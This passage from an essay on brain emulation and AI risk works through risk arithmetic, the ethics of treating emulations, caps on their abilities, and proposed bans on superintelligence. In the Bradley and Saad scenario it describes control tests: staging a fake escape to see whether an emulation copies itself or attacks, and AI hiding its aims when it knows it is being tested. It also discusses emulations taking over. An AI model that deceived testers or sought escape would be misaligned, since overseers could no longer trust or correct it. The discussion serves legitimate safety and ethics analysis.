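The answer depends on how much emulations would help and how dangerous they are themselves. If *e* were 25% instead of 10%, emulations would have to cut the risk from later AI to below 7% to be worth building.

Emulations could help make AI safe in several ways. Eth argues that a public debate about whom to upload would favour intelligent and ethical people, who could then work on AI safety much faster than anyone can now. Some methods of teaching values to AI need large amounts of human feedback, and fast emulations could supply more of it. They would also be closer in ability to the AI they were trying to control. *Superintelligence 27* adds that the first group with emulations might gain a long enough lead to develop other AI without pressure from rivals to rush.

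But emulations could also make the later transition more dangerous. Eth accepts that employers choosing whom to copy would probably care more about profit than ethics. In the fiercely competitive economy that Robin Hanson describes, companies might treat safeguards as optional. The groups of self-sacrificing copies that Shulman predicts could give one government or company overwhelming power before anyone built other kinds of AI.

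The benefits of a slower transition are also uncertain. Many people expect emulations to change the world more gradually than other AI, partly because they would be faster and more numerous than people but not cleverer. *Superintelligence 27* points out that a slow transition gives people more time to react but also lets more groups catch up, which Bostrom considers dangerous. It adds that progress in emulation might be abrupt, because an almost complete emulation may be unable to do any useful work, while a complete one could do most human jobs.

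### Would funding the research help?

Researchers can decide whether to work on emulation, but not which technology arrives first, and their work might lead to brain-like AI instead. Let *s* be the chance that a research programme makes emulation arrive first when other AI otherwise would have, and let *q* be the chance that it makes brain-like AI arrive first. In all other cases, the programme changes nothing.

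Suppose that emulation first carries a total risk of 23.5%, as in the row where emulations halve the later risk, that other AI first carries 30%, and that brain-like AI first carries 40%. The expected risk after funding the programme is

23.5% × s + 40% × q + 30% × (1 − s − q)

If the programme has a 10% chance of producing emulation first and a 30% chance of producing brain-like AI first, the total risk is about 32.4%, so it would be better not to fund it. If the two chances are swapped, the total risk falls to about 29.1%. The programme lowers the risk only if it is more than about one and a half times as likely to produce emulation first as to produce brain-like AI first.

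This assumption matters more than how much emulations would help later. With a 10% chance of emulation and a 30% chance of brain-like AI, the programme would raise the total risk to 31% even if emulations made all later AI perfectly safe. People who want to promote emulation therefore need good evidence that the research won't lead to brain-like AI first. Eth likewise supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first.

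The 40% figure for brain-like AI is also debatable. Bostrom thought brain-like AI was especially dangerous because developers could build it without understanding it. But developers don't fully understand today's trained networks either, so the extra danger may be smaller than he expected. If brain-like AI were no more dangerous than other AI, this objection to emulation research would mostly disappear. Byrnes would disagree, because he thinks a brain-like AI would be much more ruthless than current language models.

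80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. It says emulation research could be very valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and thinks the research would make emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition is hard to meet at present, because even hopeful researchers expect a human emulation to take decades, while other AI is improving quickly. If other AI reaches human level within about ten years, *s* and *q* will both be close to zero, and funding emulation research will have little effect on which AI comes first.

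Some people would accept more risk to get the technology sooner. About 60 million people die each year, and powerful AI or emulations might save many of them. *Superintelligence 27* notes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to favour speed. It adds that this reason weakens once people have a fair chance of living much longer by other means, because they then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

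Bostrom would rather start by improving human intelligence biologically, for example through genetic engineering, than by emulating brains. He would combine this with institutions that help people make wiser decisions. He expects this to bring powerful AI sooner, since smarter people would do better computer science, but thinks it would still be worthwhile because more competent people would be in charge when it came. The enhanced children would take at least a generation to grow up, so the plan would be too late if other AI arrives soon.

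### What would the builders owe to an emulation?

The arguments above concern an emulation only as a tool that might help or harm people. If it can suffer, its own interests count too. The question of whether an emulation can suffer will arise with animals first, because researchers will emulate them before they emulate people.

Anders Sandberg began to think about the problem while working on computer models of neural networks. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he switched off his computer one evening and realised he was also deleting a network. He decided it didn't matter, because the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on. But he thought a complex enough network might deserve concern.

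Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should judge how they treat a virtual animal by comparing it with the real one. If an experiment would be too painful for a living mouse, it may be too painful for an accurate emulation of a mouse. Because nobody can tell for certain whether the emulation feels anything, it is better to be safe than sorry, as IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises his view.

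The principle is useful because it doesn't require a theory of consciousness, only a judgement of how closely the model matches the animal. Eon's virtual fly leaves out so much of a living fly that the comparison is loose. Andregg nevertheless considers it a real uploaded animal and says Eon is working to give it a rich environment instead of a "test box". The precaution is a small burden for a fly, but it would be a much larger one for a mouse that researchers had created to model depression.

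Applying the principle would remove part of emulation's appeal as a research tool. Scientists hope that virtual animals will replace living ones, but if a virtual mouse deserves the same protection, replacing a living mouse with it prevents no suffering. Even so, an experimenter could turn off the virtual mouse's pain or restore the mouse to its exact earlier state after a test, which is impossible with a living mouse. Sandberg has also cautioned, Gizmodo reports, that making accurate virtual animals will probably require many experiments on real ones.

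Human emulations raise harder questions. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the steps a company would take to make an emulation safe could seriously wrong it. They imagine a company called OpenMind that creates an emulation called Emma in 2080:

1. OpenMind averages brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The result is incoherent at first, and it takes the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before Emma can think clearly.
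2. The company makes her believe that she has escaped, then watches whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again.
3. It causes stress or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. This stage takes about 10 million years of her experience, in just under two years of real time.
4. It tests groups of copies for another 10 billion years of experience, then sells Emma to the public. Armies and totalitarian governments get special editions.

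Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many of her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her political rights. They add that a mind trained so strangely might suffer in ways no human can imagine.

The paper doesn't claim that Emma's treatment is typical, and its scale is extreme. Giving her 10 million years of experience in two years would take the equivalent of five million emulations running at normal speed, far beyond any current cluster. But many of the steps are ordinary safety methods. Developers already test AI in staged situations because a system that knows it is being tested might hide its real aims.

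OpenMind could defend itself by making Emma's life happy overall. Bradley and Saad reply that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong. Helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle someone to punch her. The finished version's happiness also doesn't benefit the earlier copies that OpenMind deleted.

The company could instead train Emma to want to serve, or to agree to everything it did. But it would need her consent before that training began, so any consent the training produced would come too late. She also couldn't give informed consent to many of the tests, because they work only if she doesn't know about them.

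Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require a justification, so they don't need to prove that she is conscious. At 1%, the stage in which OpenMind shapes her values would involve an expected 100,000 years of human-like experience, much of it unpleasant. Many experts think the chance is higher than 1% for some future machines. In a 2020 survey they cite, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

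A more careful company could avoid some of these wrongs. If it copied one healthy adult instead of averaging thousands of people, the emulation should be coherent from the start and already have human values, so it would need far less training. The volunteer could discuss the tests and agree to them beforehand, and the copy would remember agreeing. But the copy might still change its mind once it was living in a computer, and the company would have to choose between releasing a powerful mind and holding a person prisoner.

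The more closely an emulation resembles a person, the more reason we have to trust it, but the more wrong it is to confine, edit or delete it. Other AI may raise the same moral problem, but its designers might be able to build useful systems without the features associated with consciousness, which are hard to leave out when emulating a whole brain.

Scientific American's essay raises the opposite worry, that emulations might replace humanity without being conscious, leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Not knowing whether emulations would be conscious is therefore a reason both to treat them well and not to let them take over.

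### Could the builders stop at human level?

Trying to improve the emulation would multiply the moral problem. If copies have the same moral standing as people, choosing the best of 100 edited copies means deleting 99 people in each round, and many of the edits would leave copies confused or in pain. Forty-nine rounds would create and delete 4,851 of them. An owner who never tried to improve the emulation would avoid this and most of the danger that editing would cause its values to drift.

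Some reasons for building an emulation don't require improving on the human brain. Medical researchers need a copy that responds to illness and treatment as a normal brain does, so editing it to be cleverer would make it less useful. Emulations that worked on AI safety would benefit from speed but might not need a new design. Only Andregg's hope of keeping up with superintelligence requires emulations to keep improving for as long as other AI does.

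An emulation could still exceed human level even if nobody changed its design. Its owner could run it a thousand times faster, if computer networks allowed, or make a thousand copies. To keep emulations at human level, a rule would have to limit their speed and number as well as changes to their design. Inspectors could enforce such a rule more easily than one on most software, because each emulation would need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but this advantage would shrink as computers improved.

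The emulation might also object. In Emma's case, OpenMind reverses any sudden gain in her abilities and suppresses her capacity to improve herself. Bradley and Saad consider this a wrong because we would never accept it for a human. Their objection is convincing when a company removes abilities that a mind has developed by itself, but less so when the company only declines to add new ones, since refusing to give an ordinary adult extra neurons does not wrong them. A ban on self-improvement falls between these cases, because it would stop an emulated person from altering their own mind in a way they had freely chosen. Governments already forbid people to do things that endanger others, so the ban could be justified if the danger was great enough.

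### Relinquishment, prohibition and rivals

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up some technologies in his 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge as well as their use. His warning also applies to a brain emulation that can copy itself onto new computers.

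Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. It shows that a powerful country can abandon a military technology, but also that a rival can take advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Brain models would be harder to give up in one respect, because the knowledge needed to build them is also needed to treat brain diseases.

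Hugo de Garis, who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that disagreement over whether to build godlike machines would lead to a war that killed billions. He expected people to divide into "Cosmists", who wanted to build the machines, and "Terrans", who would attack before the machines became too powerful to stop. He still sympathised with the Cosmists.

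De Garis got his death toll largely by extending the trend of past wars, which is a poor guide to a conflict over something new. His prediction also requires two committed sides that can't compromise. So far, opponents have used petitions and legislation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

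In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar one in the United States. By early October, no government had enacted such a ban. Critics say that nobody can define precisely where superintelligence begins, and that a ban might lead people to do the research in secret.

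Which brain models the ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence. If the term means outperforming people in nearly every mental task, an emulation of an ordinary person running at normal speed would be legal, but an improved one would not. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an unedited emulation running a thousand times faster, since Bostrom counts speed as a form of superintelligence and Chalmers doesn't.

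A ban on particular methods could have a worse effect. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments respond to a series of disasters by banning AI models more advanced than the leading one of 2030. Emulation doesn't use such models, so research on it stays legal and becomes the most promising route to strong AI. To avoid encouraging brain models by accident, a law would have to restrict what a system can do, whatever its design.

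Slowing other AI would also change the sequencing argument, but only if the slowdown were long. A pause of two or three years would make little difference, because a human emulation is probably decades away. A pause of several decades might allow emulation to arrive first, but it would also give brain-like AI time to arrive unless the pause covered that too. Bradley and Saad suggest pausing both deep learning and emulation beyond the current frontier until there is an adequate plan for safety and for how the machines are treated. They accept that this may be unrealistic, and suggest milder measures such as taxing the mistreatment of AI systems that show signs of consciousness.

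People who oppose restraint often reply that rivals would carry on. Eth argues that if the most cautious researchers stop, only less cautious ones will remain. He would rather speed up protective research than try to slow dangerous research, because very few people work on protection and one more can make a larger difference there.

This reply is somewhat persuasive. If five groups could each build an improved brain model, and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back would be about 59%. Voluntary restraint would therefore become less reliable as more groups became able to build such models.

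Bradley and Saad answer that the argument is self-fulfilling, because companies create the race by expecting each other to hurry, and there would be no race if they all disregarded the argument. They add that whoever is in the lead has a special duty not to start one. But a group that holds back alone is still unprotected, so restraint needs agreements whose compliance others can check.

The rivalry reply is much weaker for emulation than for AI in general. Schons estimates that only a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation, and that even at his optimistic prices, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Few organisations could pay for that, and none could easily hide it. Governments could therefore agree on rules restricting human emulation long before anyone was close to breaking them. But those rules would not stop a rival from reaching superintelligence with AI that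 isn't based on the brain.
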